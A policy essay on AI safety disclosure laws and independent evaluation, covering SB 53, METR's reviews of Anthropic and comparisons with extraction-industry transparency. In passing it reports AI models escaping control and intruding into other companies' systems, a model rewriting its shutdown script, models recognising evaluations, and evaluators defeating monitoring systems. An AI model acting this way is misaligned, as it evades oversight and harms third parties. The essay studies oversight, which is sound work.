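Some supporters of SB 53 do not expect it to change companies' conduct directly. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, describe it as a blueprint for transparency that generates evidence. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace developed the idea a year later in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), with Scott Singer as lead writer. On this view, AI changes so fast that a government that legislates early may lock in bad rules, while one that waits may leave people unprotected. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies reveal what they know about the risks and how they manage them, so that the next law can be better.

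Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law lets a developer report a catastrophic risk without having to reduce it. The evidence argument partly answers this objection, because a report can be useful even if the company that wrote it does nothing, but only if the law produces good evidence and legislators use it.

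So far SB 53 seems to have produced little that legislators could use publicly. They learned about loss of control in 2026 from Hugging Face, companies that chose to speak, reporters and an investigation under other laws. Illinois passed its requirement for independent audits on 6 July, before any of this came out. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Midas did use the frameworks to find a possible weakness in the law, which is that a company can publish one set of rules for the state and assess its models under another.

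It is early to judge the confidential part of the law, because the emergency office may be learning a good deal from developers' regular summaries of internal risk, and its first public report on incidents isn't due until 2027. But OpenAI's 80 cases suggest that this report could be misleading. Suppose a developer loses control of its models 80 times in a year, and one case leads to an attack on another company, but nobody is injured. If officials read the law as they did in August, the developer might report no incidents, and the annual count would be zero. A legislator who relied on that count could conclude that the problem was hypothetical.

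Ziosi and colleagues accept that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to build its capacity to evaluate models and to prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research and could improve very quickly as a result. Several of them have an interest in the approach. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the 2025 California report that first proposed it and now works at Anthropic, and another has joined the state emergency office that carries it out. That interest makes their admission that too little information about incidents may be reaching the government more persuasive.

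## Can outsiders use and check AI safety reports?

In resource industries and public finance, disclosure changed conduct most clearly where outsiders could act on the information and someone independent could check it. AI safety reports only partly meet each condition. Experts read them, but most can do little more than criticise. Checking improved quickly in 2026, mainly through METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI. Its reviews of Anthropic found problems that the company's public documents did not show. But METR needed Anthropic's invitation, and Anthropic decided how much of the evidence METR could publish.

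### Who reads them

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. It is 186 pages long, so hardly anyone outside the field will read it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed it for his newsletter readers and picked out several lapses that Anthropic had disclosed, including a production training run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour and agents with access to sensitive resources that ran without monitoring. Nobody could have discovered either of these lapses by using the company's products.

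Each group of readers has a different way of putting pressure on a developer.

| Reader | What it can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Watchdog groups | Compare a developer's conduct with its published rules and complain to the press or the state | They can't see internal tests or demand an answer |
| Outside evaluators | Test models and examine the company's reasoning | The company grants the access |
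| Journalists | Tell people who will never open a system card | They have to simplify, and often depend on experts or leaks |
| State officials | Demand documents and sue | Fines under SB 53 are small, and companies may resist |
| Investors | Sell their shares or refuse to buy any | A danger to strangers may not affect the share price |
| Business customers | Buy from another developer | They mostly learn what a product is for |

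Watchdogs depend heavily on the others. The Midas Project's complaints about OpenAI drew press coverage, but only the Attorney General can take a developer to court under SB 53. Nathan Calvin of Encode got a fuller answer when he criticised Anthropic in October. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Calvin objected that the company's safety framework had dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was acceptable, and that a second, weaker framework had no binding rules on models used inside the company. In a long public reply, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company had handled some of Calvin's other concerns badly, but defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. Calvin was able to use published documents to get a powerful company to explain itself, which has some value, but he had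 no way to make it restore the commitments.

Investors may become more important readers because Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration of research by AI. A misleading statement in a securities filing can lead to lawsuits, which gives a company more reason to be accurate there than in a blog post. The American mine safety rule also put safety information in documents that investors read. But a mine owner pays for its own accidents in fines and lost production, while most victims of an AI-assisted attack would have no connection to the developer.

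### What vendors tell the governments that buy from them

Customers have the most direct power, since they can refuse to buy. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines what companies tell customers about their AI systems through the FactSheet, a form of 23 open-ended questions from the GovAI Coalition, which has more than 600 American public bodies as members. Companies that want to sell AI to state and local governments fill in the form, and the coalition puts the answers in a searchable registry. Coalition reviewers mainly check the forms for completeness, not accuracy.

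Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers also scored 39 completed forms on a scale from one, for little or no relevant information, to three. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting the top score on that question. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score, often because they used phrases that would fit almost any system. Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance.

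Even the numbers were hard to use. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Suppose a city wants software to flag building applications that break the fire code, and one application in ten does. A program that approves every application would be right 90 percent of the time but miss every violation. The city can't tell whether the vendor's program is any better without knowing which applications the vendor tested it on, and none of the vendors used a public set of test cases.

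Many vendors treated the form as an advertisement, understandably, since the registry may be the first place a buyer sees their product. They also feared that competitors would get their answers through public records laws. Others did not know the answers because they had built their product on a larger company's model and could not see how that company had trained it. Buyers contributed to the problem too. One city employee wanted to know only whether a product met the city's needs, and vendors and buyers both acknowledged that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret technical detail.

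The forms did help start conversations. An agency that reads "mandatory human review" can ask who the reviewers are and how often they overrule the software. Kuehnert and colleagues therefore recommend using the FactSheet as a starting point, together with independent audits and trial runs, and advise the coalition not to certify products based on the forms alone.

The sample is small, comes from companies that chose to take part, and covers products such as chatbots and permit tools, not frontier models. The researchers did not check whether the answers were true or whether the forms led to better purchases. Still, these readers could refuse to buy, and they got little of the information they would need to decide. Vendors might have told a buyer more in private, but then nobody else could have checked what they said, a problem METR also faced at Anthropic.

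### METR's review of the risk report

In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR published its assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training, which is worrying because models are becoming more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

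The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public one. These examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of only the public version could still have come away with too favourable an impression.

This was a light check, because Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on the internal report and did not inspect the systems it described. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, none of which altered a conclusion. The published review was critical, so the veto did not suppress all criticism. But readers can't tell how many reviews a company has blocked. If a company commissioned four reviews and blocked the harshest, the public would see the other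 three and might reasonably conclude that things were going well.

### The November assessment

In its next project, METR learned far more but could publish less of it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. This matters for safety because a developer whose models improve faster than expected has less time to test them and repair its safeguards.

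According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

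METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate rests largely on an index that combines many test scores. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the speed-up.

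The public can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and, in METR's words, redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. The missing evidence includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR also wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have read it differently, so the public lost more from the redactions than it would have if the evidence had been clear.

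Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. A developer could use this figure to support a claim that it takes safety seriously. The Indonesian villages that Olken studied, by contrast, could not cancel an audit halfway through.

METR met less secrecy in its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine the risks of AI agents used inside their companies, and METR reported almost no redactions that mattered to its conclusions. The most likely reason for the difference is that a detailed account of how a company speeds up research could help its rivals, while a list of weak safeguards embarrasses the company.

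### What the checks turned up

METR had access to private documents, so it could compare what Anthropic told the public with what the company thought. In its public risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but said it was "not yet" a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it made a close call sound settled, and Anthropic's own threshold applied at two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July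 models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the project or see the redacted evidence, then compared METR's public report with Anthropic's framework and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the report, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR may have hastened the announcement, but Anthropic had already warned investors that it might be close to the threshold.

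Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputed the 80 percent. He used a simple model of progress:

pace of software progress = (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

If AI doubles the labour and the company also doubles the computing power, the pace doubles. The extra labour alone would have raised it by only 46 percent, so AI would explain less than half of the speed-up. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but the computing power for experiments is a separate quantity. However, Anthropic may have bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, in which case AI would account for part of that gain too. The redacted evidence might help settle this, but Tadepalli can't see it.

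Problems that METR raised in two reviews earlier in 2026 also led Anthropic to prepare revised versions of its reports. One review covered a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR 2026). The other covered the February risk report (METR 2026), where METR found that Anthropic's argument did not support its conclusion.

In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models got into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR, and that these contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Preparing for an outside check exposed the gap before METR had looked at anything. The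 account is Anthropic's own, but it is easier to believe because it is unflattering.

Outsiders have also found flaws by attacking a company's defences. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's David Rein spent three weeks trying to beat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did similar work at OpenAI and also found weaknesses, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

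### How independent is METR?

Since October, METR has had closer access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get "employee-like access" and publish its risk assessments.

| Project | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of 20 October | The internal risk report | Could veto the review or redact any part of it |
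| Assessment of 5 November | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact anything non-public |
| Team inside the company since October | Internal tools, on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk staff | No veto, but can require some redactions |

The last row is based on a Japanese news article by Kanehiro Akinai (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

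*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published a month before the new arrangement began, argues that METR is not. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. It refuses cash from developers but accepts tokens, which are worth money. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding through the RAND Corporation to Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

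The last objection is the most serious. METR has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, so it has a reason to be gentle, however scrupulous its staff are. It has still criticised Anthropic several times. It also disclosed that a member of the November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. This openness makes outright capture unlikely, but outsiders cannot see any criticism METR decided not to make.

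### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside checkers also depend on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

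The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but he said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

OpenAI has not published its investigation, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher whose job is to talk to an evaluator could still send it something he was not allowed to share. Either way, the dismissals may discourage engineers from telling METR about a weak safeguard when they are unsure exactly what they are allowed to share.

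On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September.

### Proposals for stronger checks

Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2026 that third parties regularly audit developers' safety claims, using secure access to non-public information. Each audit would have a level showing how much confidence it justifies, from a time-limited check to continuous verification meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. These levels would help readers distinguish a deep investigation from a review based on a single document, like METR's in October. The yearly audits that Illinois has enacted are narrower, since they mainly check compliance.

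Charnock and colleagues concentrate on models that developers use internally for research and engineering, because such models could do damage before the public hears of them. SB 53 does not specify in detail what its confidential summaries of these risks must contain. The paper lists what they could disclose:

- how the internal models score on tests of research ability;
- how long they work without a person steering them;
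- what share of changes to the training code a human expert reviews;
- how the company has tried to fool its own monitoring systems.

Figures like these would be useful even before an incident. If a developer reported that experts reviewed 90 percent of changes in one quarter and 40 percent in the next, an official could ask why.

Charnock and colleagues accept that disclosure has risks. Competitors could learn how a company works, attackers could study its safeguards, and news that one developer had shifted its computing power to internal research could push others to do the same. They suggest publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or to auditors bound by confidentiality agreements. That would protect the secrets, but the public would again have to trust someone else's judgement. The proposal is also untested, and the FactSheet study suggests that developers would answer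 open questions vaguely.

Some members of Congress want the government to do the checking. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

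A company can throw METR out, but it could not do that to evaluators with legal powers. Such evaluators would not necessarily tell the public more, since officials also keep secrets. They would also answer to politicians, who may want to protect a national champion or punish a company they dislike. Nigeria's audit body has a similar weakness because a senior government official chairs it.

The main constraint on audits may be staff rather than money. METR's November assessment took about 27 person-weeks of work. Ten audits a year, each taking ten times that effort, would need about 60 full-time experts. That is more than METR's whole staff, and AI companies can pay the same experts far more. Audits would also burden smaller developers more than large ones.

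An auditor that a developer chooses and pays is less independent, because it may lose the client after a harsh report. Illinois's limits on auditors' financial ties do not remove this problem, because the developer still hires the auditor. A state could instead assign auditors and charge developers a fee. Brazil's audit lottery worked partly because mayors could not choose the auditors or the year of the audit.

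### How far AI disclosure meets the conditions

The table compares AI disclosure with the resource and public finance cases that worked. These cases come from several countries, and none met every condition.

| Condition | Where it was met in cases that worked | AI disclosure in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone independent can check the facts | Public agencies measured salt in rivers near fracked wells; engineers dug up Indonesian roads | Partly: METR and a few others check some developers, by invitation |
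| The discloser can't stop the check or hide the result | Indonesian villages could not refuse an audit; Brazil published its findings | Mostly not: Anthropic dropped one check and redacted most of the key evidence in another |
| Readers can understand the information | Ugandan head teachers compared a published grant with the money they received | Only specialists, and often only in part |
| The news reaches people beyond the specialists | Local newspapers covered fracking; Brazilian radio spread audit results | Largely: the press covers AI closely, though technical caveats often get lost |
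| Somebody can act on it | Brazilian prosecutors charged mayors; Ghana's minister refused to renew a mining licence | Partly: California can sue and customers can leave, but no US state has to approve a model |
| The response costs the discloser enough | Oil companies with the most to fear from campaigners raised their payments most | Unclear: SB 53's fines are small, but bad publicity may matter more to companies about to sell shares |

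## How far does the comparison with resource payments hold?

Evidence from oil fields, clinics and village roads is useful for judging AI disclosure only if the cases are similar enough. In all of them, an organisation knows something outsiders need to know and has reasons to keep it private. But a payment is a past event, while the danger of an AI model is mostly a forecast, so AI disclosures are harder to check and their effects harder to see. On the other hand, only a few companies build the most advanced models, and outsiders can repeat some of their tests.

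### Nobody keeps a second record of a risk

Reconciliation works because the company and the treasury each record the same royalty, so a mismatch can be traced to an error or omission in the records. If an AI developer estimates a 1 percent chance that its new model will contribute to a catastrophe, an outside expert can examine the reasoning and may arrive at 4 percent, but checking records won't explain the difference.

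AI models are harder to inspect than nuclear facilities. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, whereas a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it lacks one. Models can also behave differently under test, unlike the gravel in an Indonesian road, which weighs the same whether or not an engineer is checking it. Rost cites research in which advanced models recognised safety evaluations with nearly 80 percent accuracy.

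For some facts about AI, someone besides the developer also keeps a record. A company that rents out computing power knows roughly how much a developer used, so a state could compare the two companies' figures to check whether a model's training had crossed the legal threshold for computing power. CSIS notes that California's vetoed SB 1047 would have placed duties on computing providers, while SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover only developers. Victims keep records too, so Hugging Face could publish its account of the July intrusion before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. If a model escapes its controls but stays inside the developer's network, the developer may hold the only record.

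### Rare disasters teach slowly

If a disclosure law cut the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill a million people from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, it would save an average of 5,000 lives a year. That would make it one of the most valuable safety laws, but hardly anyone could tell that it was working.

| Years | Chance of no catastrophe at 1% a year | Chance of no catastrophe at 0.5% a year |
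|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% |
| 50 | 61% | 78% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% |

Someone who initially thought the law equally likely to have halved the risk or done nothing would put the chance that it had worked at only 51 percent after ten years without a catastrophe. Reaching 90 percent would take more than 430 years without one. Researchers could detect the fall in injuries at American mines because injuries are common. In an industry with 4,000 injuries a year, a 13 percent fall means 520 fewer, while chance alone would rarely change the total by more than about 130.

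Counting near misses is one way around this problem. Suppose a developer loses control of its models 80 times in one year and 40 times in the next, and one such loss in 10,000 leads to a catastrophe. The yearly risk has fallen from 0.8 to 0.4 percent, and the drop from 80 to 40 is too large to be luck. But this assumes that the rate of one in 10,000 stays constant, which may not be true. The developer might prevent many trivial losses of control and none of the serious ones, or its models might become more capable, making each loss of control more dangerous.

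Airlines have to report near misses. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes aviation's system for exchanging these reports between companies and authorities as a possible model for AI. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems in use, the system depends on keeping reports separate from legal liability and on having investigators who are independent of both airlines and regulators. Without that separation, companies tend to suppress reports, or regulators politicise them. AI developers don't have this protection. OpenAI's admission that it had repeatedly lost control of its agents ended up in California's lawsuit, and this gives other developers a reason to keep fewer records. The state had good grounds to sue, but it is hard to punish companies for what they disclose and still get honest reports.

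Reporting also helps only if somebody acts on the reports. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to any visible response or correction.

### Dangerous details and fast-changing models

Disclosing that a company paid $7 million for a mining licence does not help anyone kill people. With AI, the details that would let a reader check a claim can also help an attacker. A developer can safely say that its model refused 98 of 100 requests for help with a pathogen. To judge that claim, an expert would want to see the requests and the answers, especially the two answers where the model should have refused.

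*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that developers could redact such material, require confidentiality agreements, or show the riskiest reports only to evaluators with strong security. The public would then rely on a few evaluators for the most important evidence, while a journalist with a project-by-project payment report can do much of the checking alone.

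AI also changes faster than mining. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) notes that a new model every few months can make earlier risk calculations obsolete. OpenAI released at least four major models between February and November 2026, so a yearly audit like the one Illinois will require may describe models that most customers no longer use. System cards avoid this delay because they come out with the model.

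System cards are still hard to compare over time because the tests change as well. A reader can compare a royalty of $10 million in 2016 with one of $12 million in 2026 by adjusting for inflation. But if a developer drops a hacking test because its new model passes nearly every task, and instead reports a score of 30 percent on a harder test, the reader can't tell how much more dangerous the new model is.

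Rost describes a partial solution from American medicine. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI medical device agree with it in advance on a range of permitted changes, and only a change outside that range needs a new review. Rost suggests that AI developers could likewise fix their thresholds and tests in advance, with a regulator stepping in when a model exceeds the thresholds. This approach would fail if a model could recognise the tests and hide its abilities.

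### Few developers and repeatable tests

By about mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified 33 models from 12 developers that had probably been trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold for systemic risk. It could not rule out that another 22 had passed the threshold. The numbers have surely grown, but a small team could still read everything these companies publish about safety. Nobody could do that with the roughly 1,000 conflict minerals reports that American companies file each year. A missing system card is also easy to notice, as Google and xAI found in 2025.

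The small number of AI developers makes the effects of disclosure harder to measure, though. Bonetti and colleagues could compare thousands of fracked wells across 16 states. In a study of twelve AI developers, one new chief executive or one serious accident could outweigh any effect of a law.

The clearest advantage of AI disclosure over disclosure of resource payments is that outsiders can repeat some of the tests, which they can't do with a past payment. If a developer reports that its model refused 98 of 100 dangerous requests, and an outside team finds that it refuses 900 of 1,000 similar ones, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The team can then investigate whether its requests were harder or the developer's claim was wrong. Repeating tests is the closest thing AI has to reconciliation, and it is better in one respect, because outsiders produce their own evidence instead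 of relying on another party's accounts.

An outside test of a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek shows the value of this and a complication. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the safety organisation Concordia AI found that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the filters DeepSeek applies to its online service, and 12 percent with them. Both figures may be accurate, but the lower one would mislead anyone who downloaded the model and ran it without the filters. Outsiders therefore need to know how a developer set up a test before they repeat it. They also can't test models that a company uses only internally or is still developing, like those that broke into Hugging Face.

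### Could development shift to companies outside the rules?

After Europe introduced payment-disclosure laws, companies that did not have to report took over some oil licences from those that did. AI customers might similarly move to developers that publish less, of which there are many. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. Only 31 had a published safety result that researchers could match to the model, and nine of those results were available by launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models. The companies may have run tests without publishing the results. The count also includes models from as far back as 2021, when developers everywhere published less, and the summary includes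 no comparable count for American companies.

Nationality explains only part of the difference. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine developers on information sharing. Anthropic got a B+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B−. China's Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D and DeepSeek a D−, but xAI also got a D and France's Mistral a D−. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Mistral as a signatory of the whole code and xAI as a signatory of its safety chapter. Signing evidently had not yet brought either company up to the level of the leading three.

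The EU's AI Act also reaches further than the payment-disclosure laws, which apply to companies registered or listed in a particular place. Gao Ya (2026) explains in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai that the Act binds foreign companies that supply the European market. Since 2 August 2026, the European AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines. Enforcement will be harder with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because copies remain in use even if the developer withdraws the model.

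An article on the Chinese site Huxiu (2026) reports that European companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models faster, and that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its industrial software. It attributes the shift to price and to American export controls, which briefly took an Anthropic model offline worldwide in June 2026. One company, Lindy, has already switched from Anthropic's Claude to a DeepSeek model, which cut the cost of running its AI by about 95 percent.

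The cost of disclosure looks tiny beside such savings. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends $20 million a year on safety documents and passes the whole cost on. A customer paying $100,000 would then pay $100,200, while the cheaper model would cost about $5,000. But the oil companies were hurt mainly by higher payments, not paperwork. In AI, the comparable harm would be a release delayed or a feature removed because the developer did not want to describe a bad test result. Nobody has measured whether covered developers have lost customers this way. If customers did shift to uncovered models, the damage would also depend on how capable those models were, and Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported in July that they were rapidly catching up.

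Some companies that the American laws don't cover also disclose voluntarily. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page policy on the risks of its models. It places each model in one of three tiers for each of four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A model weaker than the best existing open-weight model can be released under standard procedures. A stronger one needs approval from an ethics committee and tests without the online filters. If it matches the leading closed models, DeepSeek must also document a safety margin, though it has not promised to publish the full analysis.

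These tiers depend on what competitors do. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a test of hacking skill and the best closed model scores 90. If DeepSeek has a new model that scores 70, the committee must approve its release. If a competitor then releases an open-weight model that scores 75, DeepSeek's model falls into the lowest tier and no longer needs approval. This is partly reasonable, since attackers could download the competitor's model instead, but it lets the least careful company lower the standard for everyone. Liu Xiaojie (2026), also in Yicai, doubts whether companies will keep their own promises when safety conflicts with profit.

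Disclosure about open-weight models has a further gap because anyone can retrain a downloaded model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) warns that the original model's safety properties do not automatically carry over to the new version. An accurate card for the original may therefore describe a model that behaves quite differently from the one a customer is using.

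### Are nuclear power, aviation and health care better guides?

AI Frontiers considers mining and nuclear power poor models for managing AI risk, because mining accidents are fairly simple and nuclear technology changes slowly. It recommends borrowing from finance, cybersecurity and environmental protection instead. The environmental comparison is apt because the harm from AI, like the harm from the salt that fracking adds to rivers, falls mainly on people outside the company.

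Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, are more optimistic about nuclear power. They argue from it and three other fields that thorough documentation makes dangerous technology safer. Throughout development, makers of aircraft software must keep records that regulators can audit. In health care, courts struggle to tell whether a doctor or an AI system caused an injury, so Kierans and colleagues want developers to document how they built and tested their systems. They also cite research on nuclear power which found that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts consider how well an operator manages risk, not just whether it meets the legal minimum.

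Insurers could be useful readers of AI safety documents. If a developer paid $50 million a year for insurance and got a 10 percent discount for good records, the $5 million saving would be five times the largest fine for a single violation of SB 53. But insurers base prices on past losses, and there have been no AI catastrophes.

Courts may not need such data. In 1932 an American court found a tugboat owner negligent for not carrying a working radio, although most tugboats had none, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. Kierans and colleagues argue that a court could similarly hold an AI developer to a voluntary safety standard that few companies follow. A developer that has published its own warnings about catastrophe would find it harder to claim that it did not know the risk. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that such lawsuits come only after the harm.

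The examples from Kierans and colleagues don't isolate the effect of documentation, because they don't include accident rates with and without it, and aviation regulators can also refuse to certify an aircraft. Most of the records go to inspectors, not the public, so these industries are better evidence for verification than for disclosure. Kierans and colleagues also describe how Japan's nuclear industry complied with formal procedures before the 2011 Fukushima disaster while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge".

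Rost reaches a gloomier conclusion by asking what prevents outsiders from judging an AI system in the first place.

| Obstacle | Rost's example | Does disclosure remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The owner keeps information secret | Software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend | Yes |
| There is too much to review | More than 1,250 AI medical devices | Partly |
| Technical committees decide what legal terms such as "fairness" mean | The EU AI Act | Partly |
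| Nothing physical to inspect | Nuclear inspection as a model for AI | No |
| The system behaves differently under test | Government tests of advanced models in Britain | No |
| The developer sets and judges its own standards | Voluntary safety commitments | No |

Oil payments in Angola belong in the first row because anyone could have understood the figures if the companies had published them. Advanced AI also faces the last three obstacles. When a developer publishes a framework that it wrote, applied and interpreted itself, readers learn how the company judges its own conduct.

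The last "No" is too strong, because the Midas Project could hold OpenAI to frameworks the company wrote itself, and METR has reviewed Anthropic's reasoning from outside. Rost, who made all the ratings alone, acknowledges that the six cases can't show whether oversight fails because AI is so capable or because the rules are weak. Of the five arrangements that govern AI directly, the FDA did best. It was strained on only one of six criteria, and it can order a product off the market. Voluntary commitments were strained or failing on all six.
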